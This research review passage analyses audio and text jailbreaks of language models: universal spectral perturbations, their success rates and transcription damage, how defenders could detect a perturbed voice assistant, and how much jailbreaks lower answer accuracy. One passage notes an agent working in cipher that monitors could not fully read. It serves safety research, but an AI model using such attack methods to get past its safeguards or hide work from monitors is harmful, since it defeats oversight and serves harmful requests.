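Wang and colleagues report a 49.04% success rate on the same model with a single random combination, while Cheng and colleagues needed 32 attempts to reach about the same rate. The two groups used different requests. Cheng and colleagues also counted only harmful responses of more than 50 words, and Wang and colleagues sent a written instruction with the audio, which may have made compliance more likely. A rival attack that succeeds about half the time on its first try in Wang and colleagues' set-up would presumably do much better with 31 more.

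Allowing only one attempt is defensible because GRM is meant for an attacker who alters every input in advance and can't try thousands of edits on somebody else's request. But that attacker wouldn't pick an edit at random either, and GRM learned its perturbation from 416 training requests that the rival methods didn't use. A fairer test would have tried all the edits on those training requests, kept the one with the best combination of success and WER, and applied it to every input.

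The WER figures for the edits also measure a loss that the original attackers would not incur, because they edit only their own requests. SSJ does not alter other people's speech either. Its average success rate is slightly higher than GRM's, though the judge overcounted SSJ's successes by more than it did GRM's.

The study also includes two attacks that add text to a request, GCG and AutoDAN, with average success rates of 36% and 76%. These rates aren't comparable with GRM's, because Wang and colleagues generated the text for LLaMA-2-7B, a text-only model, whereas GRM used the gradients of each model it attacked. The WER for the text attacks isn't comparable either, because it counts the added text.

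GRM doesn't beat its rivals on every measure. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the Jailbreak-AudioBench edits led to a lower word error rate (WER) than GRM did, 12.18% against 16.00%, though they succeeded less often. The two methods' average quality scores, 6.30 and 6.33, are too close to show which is better. Comparing versions of GRM with different bands, or with and without the penalty, gives much better evidence than comparing GRM with its rivals.

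### A larger budget did not clearly help

Besides perturbing more of the spectrum, an attacker can raise the perturbation budget. Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* with an attack called WhisperInject. It perturbs a recording of a harmless sentence, such as a question about the weather, so that the model gives a harmful answer unrelated to the sentence. They tried three budgets on the smaller, 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni.

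| Budget relative to the smallest | Successes out of 23, by StrongREJECT | Successes out of 23, by Llama Guard | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (87.0%) | 21 (91.3%) | 0.696 |
| 1.5 | 15 (65.2%) | 19 (82.6%) | 0.648 |
| 2.5 | 19 (82.6%) | 21 (91.3%) | 0.591 |

StrongREJECT scores a response on how specific and convincing it is, as well as on whether the model refused. STOI, an estimate of speech intelligibility, fell steadily as the budget grew, while attack success fell and then rose.

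The dip in the middle probably means nothing, since a difference of five successes in only 23 requests could well be chance. When Dingeto and colleagues kept the smallest budget and changed only the harmless sentence, successes varied between 17 and 20. There is too little data to show that a larger budget is useless, but the results give an attacker no reason to use one. The smallest budget already worked on most requests, which left little room for improvement.

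The loss of sound quality may also matter more than the paper suggests. Dingeto and colleagues report that listeners recognised the harmless sentence 100% of the time, even at the larger budgets. But the researchers quoted the sentence to listeners, asked whether the recording sounded like it, and told them to judge the content and ignore the quality of pronunciation. People who know what they are supposed to hear can follow very poor recordings. The test shows that the sentence was still recognisable, but not whether anybody would find the recording strange.

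The WhisperInject experiments did not measure transcription or answers to ordinary questions. This matters less than it would for GRM, because each WhisperInject perturbation is made for a specific input. The attacker's risk is that a person who hears the recording gets suspicious.

### How much speech would reveal the attack?

An attacker who uses GRM risks someone noticing the bad transcripts. A company that suspects its voice assistant has been attacked could play it sentences with known transcripts, play an equal amount of speech to a version it trusts, and compare the error rates. How many words would it need to detect a difference?

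The usual convention, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also applies to language models, is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If each word is right or wrong independently of the others, the number of words in each sample is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the clean WER and p₂ the WER under attack. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% (in a two-sided test) and the 80%. Because the difference is squared, a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many words to detect.

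| Model and perturbation | WER, without and with attack | Words per sample | Speaking time at 160 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, full spectrum without penalty | 3.03% → 25.46% | 34 | 13 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, GRM | 6.32% → 16.00% | 160 | 1 minute |
| LLaMA-Omni2, GRM | 11.04% → 15.51% | 900 | 6 minutes |
| MERaLiON, GRM | 4.93% → 6.71% | 2,700 | 17 minutes |
| Qwen2-Audio, GRM | 3.03% → 3.59% | 16,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

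A tester would detect the crude perturbation within about four messages the length of the one to Anna, but would need almost 500 times as much speech to detect GRM on the same model. With two separate samples of about 10,000 words each, the size of Wang and colleagues' own test, a tester would detect the rise only about 60% of the time. Their comparison is more precise than that because they used the same clips for both conditions.

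For the test described here, the real numbers would be higher. The formula is only approximate for a sample as small as 34 words. More importantly, word errors are not independent. An unfamiliar accent, a noisy recording or a passage full of rare names causes many errors together, so ten errors from one speaker are weaker evidence about the model than ten errors from ten speakers.

On LibriSpeech, the uncertainty in word error rate (WER) depends heavily on whether errors are treated as independent. Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, tested a speech recogniser with a WER of 3.77% on all 2,620 clips. If the errors in those roughly 52,000 words were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3.61% to 3.93%. Liu and Peng got 3.54% to 4.00% when they treated each clip as a unit, and 3.33% to 4.23% when they treated all of a speaker's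 clips as a unit.

The last interval is 2.7 times as wide as the first, and narrowing it to match would take about 7.5 times as much speech. If the same factor applied to the defender's test, the 16,000 words would grow to 120,000, or more than 12 hours of speech. The 34 words would grow to about 250, still less than two minutes.

*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) explains that recording more speech from the same few people helps only to a limited extent, because the differences between speakers remain. In its example, detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups takes about 35 speakers in each group. LibriSpeech's 40 test speakers have about 65 clips each, so if Wang and colleagues took their 500 clips in speaker order, their test may include only about eight speakers.

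A defender can avoid most of this by playing the *same* recordings to both versions, so that a difficult speaker is equally difficult for each. Liu and Peng compared two recognisers this way and found a difference of 0.52 points. Even after grouping by speaker, the interval was 0.32 to 0.71, much narrower than for a single recogniser. If GRM's effect varies between speakers roughly as much as that difference did, about 13,000 words would be enough to detect it. Grouping still matters in paired tests. In an earlier paper, *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019), Liu and Peng found that grouping should make intervals for such differences about 1.5 times as wide on one set of conversations and twice as wide on a set of meetings.

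The defender may be able to compare the two versions' transcripts directly, without statistics. If both versions receive identical audio files and neither uses random sampling, their transcripts should match word for word. GRM adds at least one wrong word in every 180 on Qwen2-Audio. If those errors are spread evenly, comparing about 530 words, or three and a half minutes of speech, would reveal a difference 95% of the time. Small differences in hardware or software can also change a word, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove an attack.

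An even quicker test is to ask for something harmful. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful responses to 19% of the test requests without an attack and to 92% with GRM, so putting ten such requests to both the suspect assistant and a trusted one would usually be enough to tell them apart.

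## Why does optimising for a jailbreak damage transcription and answers?

A perturbation that makes a model comply also damages its transcripts, mainly because the usual objective rewards only compliance. Many different perturbations can stop a model from refusing, and the optimiser scores them the same way whether or not they leave the message to Anna intact.

Researchers have suggested three other causes. The damage may grow as the perturbation covers more of the spectrogram, the perturbation may contain sounds that the model recognises as words, and the perturbed request may lose its meaning. All of these could be true at once. Researchers have tested the effects of the objective and of coverage by varying one factor at a time, but the evidence on speech-like sounds and lost meaning comes mostly from transcripts, single examples and plots.

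### An objective that ignores speech

The model uses the same encoder output to refuse requests and to transcribe speech, so the shared encoder must be involved in the damage. It is unclear whether a jailbreak has to disrupt speech understanding to work, or whether the damage is a by-product.

The protective perturbation from Jin and colleagues, which encourages refusals, does about as much damage as the jailbreak from Wang and colleagues. When the full spectrum of Qwen2-Audio's input was perturbed, word error rate (WER) rose by 20.0 percentage points in Jin's test and 22.4 in Wang's. The clean baselines differed, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the damage can't be specific to suppressing refusals if encouraging them does nearly as much harm.

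The drift penalty in GRM is a more direct test. It adds a term to the objective that grows with the squared distance between the encoder's summaries of the perturbed and clean audio. On the full spectrum, the penalty alone removed about half of the added word errors, and the attack succeeded slightly more often. At least half of the damage was therefore a by-product. As Wang and colleagues increased the penalty on their chosen bands, WER fell and attack success declined slightly, as one would expect if the penalty itself causes the improvement.

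Jin and colleagues tried a similar remedy, adding a term to their objective that measured how badly Whisper transcribed the perturbed audio. On the full spectrum, this lowered the word error rate only from 26.85% to 24.73%, removing about a tenth of the damage, and they dropped the term from their final design.

They may have given the term too little weight. Whisper may also have been able to transcribe much of the speech correctly all along, and many of the errors may have been refusals instead of transcripts. The language model produces refusals, so a term based on Whisper's transcript would not detect them. A penalty on the encoder's output limits both kinds of damage, because it restricts everything the perturbation can do to the language model.

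Optimised perturbations also do more harm than random noise. In the GRM experiments, noise under the same constraints raised WER by 0.26 points, while a perturbation optimised on 48 chosen bands without the penalty raised it by 0.95. Loudness may explain some of this difference.

### Is there a separate safety signal to attack?

If the encoder's output had a separate component for refusal, an attacker could in principle change it without changing the words. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for such a component in five models. They played harmful and harmless spoken requests to each model and used the average difference between its internal values for the two groups to define a direction. They then removed that direction at one point in the model at a time and measured how much this reduced the model's tendency to begin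 its answer with a refusal word.

On Qwen2.5-Omni, the score for this lean averaged 6.85 before any change. Removing the direction at layer 16 of the 28-layer language model lowered the score by 7.10. Removing the corresponding direction where the audio enters the language model lowered it by only 0.013, and removing 16 directions there at once lowered it by 0.14. The other four models showed the same contrast.

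The audio still matters, since replacing the encoder's output with zeros lowered the score by 4.7 in a test on 16 clips. A natural interpretation is that the encoder's output conveys what the person said, and the language model uses this to decide whether to refuse. This fits a result from Foo and Lee, who removed directions at layer 16 while the model processed audio. Removing a direction computed from written requests had 99% of the effect of removing one computed from speech. If so, an attacker who can change only the sound would have to influence the decision through the same vectors that carry the words.

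These experiments used ordinary synthetic speech, not adversarial perturbations, and an optimiser may find more complicated changes than removing a few directions. Part of the effect came from phrasing, because most harmless requests followed templates and the harmful ones did not. With more natural harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, but was still far larger than at layer 8. Foo and Lee also caution that they located where the lean towards refusal depends on this direction, which may not be where the model computes the refusal.

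### A limit on the damage

Jin and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a perturbation can harm an ordinary task. They use it to defend a protective perturbation, but the derivation doesn't depend on the perturbation's purpose.

A perturbation that covers k Mel bands over T time steps changes at most k × T values, each by no more than the budget ε, so the changes add up to at most kTε. A 30-second recording has about 3,000 time steps, so 48 bands contain about 144,000 values and all 128 bands contain about 384,000.

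Next, Jin and colleagues assume that the encoder's sensitivity is limited. Some constant L exists such that

size of the change in the encoder's output ≤ L × kTε

They then make a similar assumption about the language model. The task loss is a number that rises as the model gives the correct output a lower probability. If a change of one unit in the encoder's output can change this loss by at most G, then

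change in task loss ≤ G × L × k × T × ε

The last step uses the mean value theorem, under which the change in loss depends on the slope at some point between the clean and perturbed outputs. G must therefore hold along the whole path between them, which is a stronger assumption when the perturbation is large.

With everything else fixed, cutting the number of bands from 128 to 48 lowers the limit to 37.5% of its original value. Halving the budget would lower it to 50%.

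The formula makes it plausible that a narrower perturbation does less harm, but it doesn't prove that this is why the harm falls in practice. It only sets an upper limit on the damage. If L and G are large, the limits for 48 and 128 bands could both be far above any damage that actually occurs, so the narrower perturbation could still do just as much harm. Jin and colleagues argue that the two constants should be moderate, but they don't measure either. The formula also limits the loss rather than WER. A model can give every word in the message to Anna a lower probability and still transcribe them all correctly. A tiny change in the loss can also turn "Thursday" into "Tuesday" if the two were almost equally likely.

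Their argument for a moderate L has a gap as well. They choose bands that have little influence on Whisper's transcription loss, and infer that the encoder's output is stable when those bands change. But the output might change considerably in ways that have little effect on Whisper's decoder. The encoder's output must change somewhat, because otherwise perturbing these bands could not change whether the model refuses.

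### Fewer bands matter more than better bands

The measured damage falls much faster than the limit. The next table compares both studies' perturbations on Qwen2-Audio. The GRM rows use the versions with the drift penalty.

| Perturbation | Share of spectrum covered | Rise in WER, percentage points | Share of the full-spectrum rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMGuard, 16 chosen bands | 12.5% | 0.76 | 4% |
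| ALMGuard, 48 chosen bands | 37.5% | 1.85 | 9% |
| ALMGuard, all 128 bands | 100% | 20.00 | 100% |
| GRM, 48 chosen bands | 37.5% | 0.56 | 5% |
| GRM, 48 random bands | 37.5% | 1.09 | 10% |
| GRM, all 128 bands | 100% | 10.69 | 100% |

In ALMGuard, the first 48 bands added an average of about 0.04 points of WER each, and the remaining 80 added about 0.23 each. This could be because the method ranks bands partly by how little they matter for transcription, which leaves many of the most important ones until last. Alternatively, speech may be redundant across frequencies, so that a recogniser fails only when too little of the spectrum is left clean.

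The random bands in GRM help separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues picked them without regard to speech, and they still caused only a tenth of the full-spectrum damage. Going from 128 bands to 48 random ones lowered WER by 9.60 points, and replacing the random bands with chosen ones lowered it by another 0.53. The number of bands therefore accounts for about 95% of the total reduction, and their choice for the rest.

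This split assumes that the random-band version also used the drift penalty, which the paper implies but doesn't state. If it did not, the fair comparison is with the versions that lacked the penalty, and the choice of bands matters even less. The split also rests on one random set of bands and a single result for each version, so the 0.53 points could easily change in a repeat, though the effect of coverage is far too large for such variation to matter.

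When Wang and colleagues chose bands with a different version of Whisper, the results supported the same conclusion. On LLaMA-Omni2, only 28% of the bands stayed the same, yet WER hardly changed.

These experiments changed coverage directly, so they are good evidence that wider perturbations do more damage. They don't show whether the spread across frequencies matters or only the total amount of change, because a wider perturbation with the same budget per value can also be larger overall. Researchers could separate the two by comparing a protective perturbation on 48 bands with one on all 128 bands and 37.5% of the budget per value, since the formula gives both the same limit. If the wider perturbation still caused more errors, the spread itself would be harmful.

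A plot from Dingeto and colleagues shows that an optimised perturbation can spread over a broad range of frequencies when nothing confines it. This fits the coverage explanation, but a plot can't show which of those frequencies the attack needed or which harmed the speech.

### Perturbations that sound like speech

An optimiser can also damage a transcript by adding sounds that resemble words. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) found this in SALMONN-7B, an audio-language model that receives features from both Whisper and BEATs, which recognises non-speech sounds. They optimised several recordings to make the model produce hateful text, and tracked how Whisper transcribed each one during optimisation.

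Early in the optimisation, Whisper transcribed a recording of "What is the highest mountain in the world?" with "hardest" instead of "highest", a WER of 12.5%. Later the transcript read "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world", a WER of 50%. Whisper first transcribed a piece of music as "Perfect Love", but later transcribed it as first-person abuse, including the words "I'm a bigot man". BEATs also began to include "speech" among its labels for the music, although people could not make out any words in the added noise.

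These transcripts come from Whisper, so the errors can't be replies by the language model. They show that optimisation can change which words a recogniser transcribes. If a universal perturbation did this to the message to Anna, the transcript might contain extra words or replace some of the original ones.

It is less clear that the speech-like content makes the jailbreak work. Gupta and colleagues noticed that attack success sometimes jumped when the transcript became especially unpleasant, but the same optimisation could have caused both. When they started the optimisation from silence, the transcript stayed at the single word "you" and success never exceeded 10%, whereas with random noise the transcripts became increasingly hostile and success passed 30%. This hints that the speech-like content helps, but noise may be easier to optimise from for other reasons.

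Their quieter attacks show that such content isn't necessary. When they limited or hid the changes to make them less noticeable, the transcripts stayed correct throughout, yet the attacks still succeeded on 7% to 40% of harmful prompts. Tighter limits did not consistently weaken the attacks. Success was also almost unrelated to accuracy on 20 written reasoning questions.

Not every jailbreak could necessarily be as harmless. In these experiments, the harmful prompt was text and the recording only accompanied it, so the attack could succeed even if the model misheard the recording completely. In Wang and colleagues' attack, by contrast, the recording contains the request itself. Gupta and colleagues also trained their perturbations to produce hateful text, which may be why the transcripts sounded hateful. A perturbation trained to produce a compliant opening might sound like something else,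 or like nothing at all.

Wang and colleagues report only the total word errors for GRM. A simple first check would be to divide these into replaced, missing and added words. Many added words would suggest that the audio contains speech-like content or that the model replied instead of transcribing, and reading the outputs would usually show which. To test whether the words themselves cause a jailbreak, researchers could compare an optimised recording with an ordinary recording of somebody reading its transcript.

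### When the model loses track of the request

Attack success falls once a perturbation covers too much of the spectrum. Wang and colleagues attribute this to semantic drift, the loss of the request's meaning.

Their one failed example, in which the model answered a request for a data-selling script with screenwriting advice, fits this account. The model had apparently retained only the word "script" from the request. The attack failed even though the answer opened compliantly, which is all the objective rewards.

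Drift does not seem to be the main reason that full-spectrum attacks fail. The drift penalty reduced drift and presumably helped the model recognise requests more accurately too, but it gained the attacker only two more successes out of 104. Drift also does not easily explain why changing bands on LLaMA-Omni2 made the attack much weaker, since transcription did not get much worse.

These results make large-scale mishearing an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. They don't rule out subtler drift, because losing one word can change a request's meaning while barely affecting the average WER. Wang and colleagues could test their explanation by counting how many of the failed attacks in their existing data ended in a refusal and how many in an irrelevant answer. If drift limits success, irrelevant answers should become more common as coverage grows.

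Wang and colleagues also plot the model's internal representations with t-SNE, a method that arranges data in two dimensions so that similar items tend to sit close together. Requests with the GRM perturbation form a tight group, separate from the same requests without it. They take this as a sign that the attack shifts representations in a distinctive way. But the plot uses the model's final layer, which largely reflects what the model is about to write. Inputs that all lead to the same compliant opening could form a group there even if the model processed each request correctly. Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot also don't reliably reflect distances between the model's representations.

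A jailbreak can succeed without erasing the signs that a request is harmful. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on six audio-language models. Using only a model's internal values, the probes had to distinguish harmful requests that had received unsafe answers from harmless requests. On Qwen2-Audio, the probes became increasingly accurate in the middle and later layers, while the probability of starting a refusal stayed near zero. The other five models showed a similar pattern.

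That evidence is correlational. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, or differences in how the recordings were made. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee found that harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable at layer 8, but removing the direction that separated them had only about a seventieth of the effect it had at layer 16. In addition, Liao and colleagues studied only jailbreaks that worked. A model that has produced a harmful answer must usually have understood some of the request, so these cases are weak evidence of how often drift causes other attempts to fail.

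An automatic evaluator that accepts irrelevant answers can also hide the effect of drift, because an attack can lose the meaning of more and more requests before its measured success rate falls. *JPS* (2025), a paper on image-based jailbreaks, describes an evasive answer that strayed from the attacker's instruction but that an automatic evaluator still counted as a success. It also reports that results on Qwen2-VL got worse after the first round of optimisation, though it doesn't establish that drift was the reason.

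## Does a jailbroken model answer less well?

Jailbreaks can reduce a model's accuracy by anything from almost nothing to most of it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of Claude models, the weakest model lost about a third of its accuracy on average, and the strongest lost less than a tenth. All the good evidence comes from text models. There seems to be no published test of how often an audio or image jailbreak makes a model's answers wrong.

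### Absolute and relative loss

Nikolić and colleagues calculate the jailbreak tax from the accuracy of the original model, before refusal training (BaseUtil), and that of the jailbroken model on the questions it does not refuse (JailUtil):

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, correctly answers 64.6% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Under a jailbreak it averages 39.1%, a loss of 25.5 percentage points, or 39.5% of its original score. The larger Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason at length before answering, drops from 97.0% to 73.2% on CloningScenarios, a test about laboratory work with DNA. It loses nearly as many points, 23.8, but only 24.5% of its original score.

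Multiple-choice tests make the relative loss look smaller than it is, because a model can score by guessing. WMDP, a set of questions on biosecurity and related subjects, offers four options each, so blind guessing earns about 25%. Haiku 4.5 falls from 82.2% to 55.1% on the biology questions, a relative loss of 33%. But it started only 57.2 points above guessing, and losing 27.1 of those points is a loss of 47%. A jailbreak that destroyed all of a model's knowledge would show a relative loss of about 70% on WMDP and nearly 100% on maths problems that ask for a number.

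The two main studies also treat refusals differently. Suppose a model normally gets 80 out of 100 questions right. After a jailbreak, it refuses 20 and gets 60 of the other 80 right. Nikolić and colleagues would leave out the refusals and compare 75% with 80%, a tax of 6%. Zhu and colleagues score every question, so they would compare 60% with 80% and report a loss of 25%. This larger figure reflects the attacker's overall chance of getting a correct answer, while the 6% reflects only the accuracy of the answers the model gives.

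### Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic

Harmful answers are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues took harmless questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They could then jailbreak the models and check whether the answers were correct.

The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. The simplest was a standing instruction not to answer questions on a topic, which made the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 refuse 99.6% of grade-school maths problems. The second was to train models on examples of refusals. The third, used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, relied on the model's safety training. They reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drugs while keeping the numbers, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. Since the odd subject matter might confuse a model, they also wrote a version of each problem about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if Claude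 could solve that version.

The experiments were well controlled. Simply telling the models to ignore the instruction not to answer restored their answers with no loss of accuracy. Models trained to refuse maths also did as well as before on questions about social science and the humanities. Any loss of accuracy under a more elaborate jailbreak therefore comes from the jailbreak rather than from an earlier loss of ability.

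The losses in accuracy varied widely across the eight attacks. The largest came from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. It reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school maths by about 91%, from 94% to about 8%. Fine-tuning the refusals away, or showing the model many examples of compliance, reduced accuracy only slightly. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks obtained an answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%.

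Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak succeeds and how much it reduces the model's accuracy. Accuracy also did not consistently fall more on harder problems. The PAIR jailbreak removed over 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but even more on grade-school problems.

An earlier paper, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), did find a trade-off. The researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered the requests without a jailbreak. They also tested GPT-4o on 171 harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

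Part of this relation may come from how they measured refusals. They searched responses for stock refusal phrases, so an incoherent reply counted as compliance. A jailbreak that merely confuses a model would then seem very good at overcoming refusals, and would also produce bad answers. The trade-off may still be real, but a measure that excluded gibberish would have tested it better.

PAIR's 91% is also hard to interpret because the rewriting may change the problem, in which case the model may correctly answer a different question. This is similar to the semantic drift in audio attacks. To reduce this risk, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in one version of the attack to change only the text around the question. They could also have given the rewritten problems to the original model, which should not refuse them. If the original model failed too, the rewriting would be the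 cause.

Other errors are clearly failures of reasoning. One problem asks how much more one worker earns than another after 20 shipments and several raises. Claude solved it when the cargo was harmless and refused when the cargo was drugs. Under a jailbreak that left the problem intact, Claude answered at length but assigned shipments to the wrong pay rates, and got 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20.

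### More capable models lost less

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's Claude models. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed systems. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher, and the others use techniques such as role play or misleading instructions. The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science tests.

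They ran Opus 4.6 both normally and with maximum thinking, which makes it reason at length before answering. The losses below are calculated from their reported accuracies, averaged over the jailbreaks. The first two columns cover all five tests, and the last three give the relative loss on individual tests.

| Claude model | Average loss, points | Average relative loss | GPQA Diamond | WMDP Bio | CloningScenarios |
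|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.4 | 33.1% | 39.5% | 33.0% | 31.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 16.0 | 24.3% | 26.8% | 13.7% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8 | 18.6% | 23.7% | 10.0% | 27.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | 11.8% | 17.8% | 6.9% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 8.9 | 11.4% | 17.5% | 5.9% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.1 | 7.7% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 24.5% |

The paper's abstract compares the first and last rows, which differ in both the model and the amount of thinking. The rows between them show that thinking isn't the main reason for the difference, since even without thinking, Opus 4.6 lost only about a third as much as Haiku 4.5.

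A risk assessor may care more about a jailbroken model's remaining accuracy than about how much it lost. On every test, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want this result, because it means the company can no longer use a reassuring argument in its own safety cases.

Much of the improvement comes from better cipher reading. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models and found that accuracy rose with success at decoding the question (correlation 0.79), and that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. With jailbreaks that don't use ciphers, the loss fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%.

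Nikolić and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about capability. Their losses stayed about as high when they moved from the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 to the 405-billion one. This is probably because several of their attacks used another model to rewrite or translate the question, and in PAIR the rewriting model was the same whatever the target. If the rewriting drops a number from the question, a stronger target can't recover it, whereas a cipher preserves the whole question for any model able to read it. The two studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. Running the rewriting attacks on the Claude models could test it.

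### Reasoning, recall and length

Jailbreaks harmed reasoning more than recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test needs by measuring how much accuracy rises when a model reasons before answering. The gain was 25 points on GPQA Diamond and 1 point on WMDP Bio. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that coping with a complicated jailbreak uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, but they did not test this. The three strongest models without extra thinking generally lost more performance on tests that needed more reasoning. Haiku 4.5 showed little sign of this pattern, presumably because it often failed to decode the question and so never reasoned about it. Zhu and colleagues rightly call the pattern suggestive, since it rests on only five tests.

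They also found that longer jailbreaks reduce accuracy more. They ranked the jailbreaks by how many tokens each adds to the input and by how much accuracy is lost. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69, where 1 means they match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The relation also held among ciphers alone (0.59) and among the other jailbreaks alone (0.72). How unusual the text was, as measured by a model, made no clear difference. Longer jailbreaks also tend to be more elaborate, so length itself may not be the cause.

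Length may explain the odd result in the last row of the table. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, reasoning raises scores by 33 points on both GPQA Diamond and CloningScenarios, but jailbreaks lower them by 5.5% on GPQA Diamond and 24.5% on CloningScenarios, so the need for reasoning can't explain the difference. CloningScenarios questions are long, and the median jailbreak adds nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with about 2,200 on GPQA Diamond.

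CloningScenarios also accounts for two thirds of that model's total loss in points. Without it, the average relative loss would be 3.5% instead of 7.7%. The accuracies without a jailbreak are all multiples of 1/33, so the test probably has 33 questions, and 97.0% means 32 correct answers. That is a small sample for judging whether jailbreaking still noticeably lowers the strongest model's accuracy.

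An average over 28 jailbreaks is also a poor guide to what a capable attacker could do, because that attacker would choose a good one, and most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current filters. The strongest attack in the study barely reduced accuracy on these tests, and versions that evaded the filters better didn't reduce it any further.

### What the multiple-choice tests miss

For every jailbreak and test, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak. This is a sensible way to imitate an attacker who experiments, since no single prompt was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks. But they chose the best prompt using the same questions they reported results on, and the highest of ten noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. On a 33-question test, if all ten prompts had a true accuracy of 50% and their results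 were independent, the best would average about 63%. The actual inflation is smaller because the prompts share the same questions. It should still favour the jailbroken models, because chance can't raise a score much when it is already near 100%, so the true loss of accuracy may be larger than reported.

The answer options also help the jailbroken model. In half of the ten strategies, the model first reasons about the disguised question and then receives the options in plain text, so it could recognise a likely answer even if it had decoded only part of the question. A request for a harmful plan doesn't come with four options, one of them correct.

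Jailbreaks may impair agents more than they impair models answering multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent that could search the web and delegate work. The agent used a version of Opus 4.6 that lacked the usual refusals, and it scored 58.6% when it was not jailbroken. Nine jailbreaks reduced this score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the multiple-choice tests. The losses for individual jailbreaks ranged from 2% to 76%.

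Part of this large loss comes from asking the agent to work in cipher as well as read it. Zhu and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models reason badly in ciphers they can translate accurately. The agent only partly complied, writing between a quarter and three quarters of its work, depending on the cipher, in plain text that a monitor could have read. The loss might therefore exceed 40% if the agent worked entirely in cipher, but it might be smaller if an attacker adapted the jailbreaks better. Nikolić and colleagues mention AgentHarm, an earlier test of agents that found little loss but used only one jailbreak.

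Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models. They expect the general trends to hold for other model families and call for tests on them. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) covers Llama and Qwen models, but its jailbreaks change a model's weights instead of its input. The damage depended on the method. Supervised training on examples left models confused and generally less able. Models jailbroken through reinforcement learning complied whether or not they could do what the user asked, and when asked about things that don't exist, they nearly always made something up. A multiple-choice test would miss this fault because one of the options is always right.

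The harmless questions also stand in for harmful ones. They measure how much wrapping a question in the jailbreak worsens the answer, since Claude would answer the bare question without any jailbreak. These tests will not detect whether a model that complies with a harmful request still withholds details.

### Does this carry over to sound and images?

The relation with length in the text results suggests that an audio perturbation causes only a small loss of answer quality, because it doesn't lengthen the input. But the loss could also be large, because a perturbation, unlike a cipher, may corrupt the question. At one stage of the optimisation by Gupta and colleagues, a recogniser transcribed the question about the world's highest mountain as "Food is the hottest mountain in the world." A better language model might infer what the speaker meant, but it can't recover a name or a quantity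 that the encoder has lost. The advantage of more capable models could therefore be much smaller for audio than for text, unless their encoders improve too.

The text results are more likely to apply when the request is typed and the sound or image only accompanies it, because the model can then read the request perfectly.

GRM, an attack by Wang and colleagues, barely affects Qwen2-Audio's transcripts of ordinary speech, which suggests that the model still recognizes most requests correctly. But word error rates don't measure the quality of the model's answers, such as whether a program it writes will run.

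Researchers rarely check whether a jailbroken model answers less well. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares attacks and defences on ten open models by attack success, refusals of harmless requests and delay, but doesn't score whether the answers are correct. For images, *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) notes that some jailbreak images make a model answer questions about the picture wrongly, and argues that this doesn't matter to an attacker who is also the user. That is reasonable for questions about the picture, but the attacker would still want a correct answer to the harmful request.

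The nearest measurement for images is in *JPS*, where one attack on MiniGPT-4 had a success rate of 86.7% but fulfilled the request in only 78.1% of cases. Both figures come from judging the responses without comparing them with known answers or an unrestricted model's responses, so they do not measure the jailbreak tax. Work on text models has a similar limitation. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) criticizes evaluators for still mostly checking whether a response is harmful, and proposes comparing responses with reference answers.

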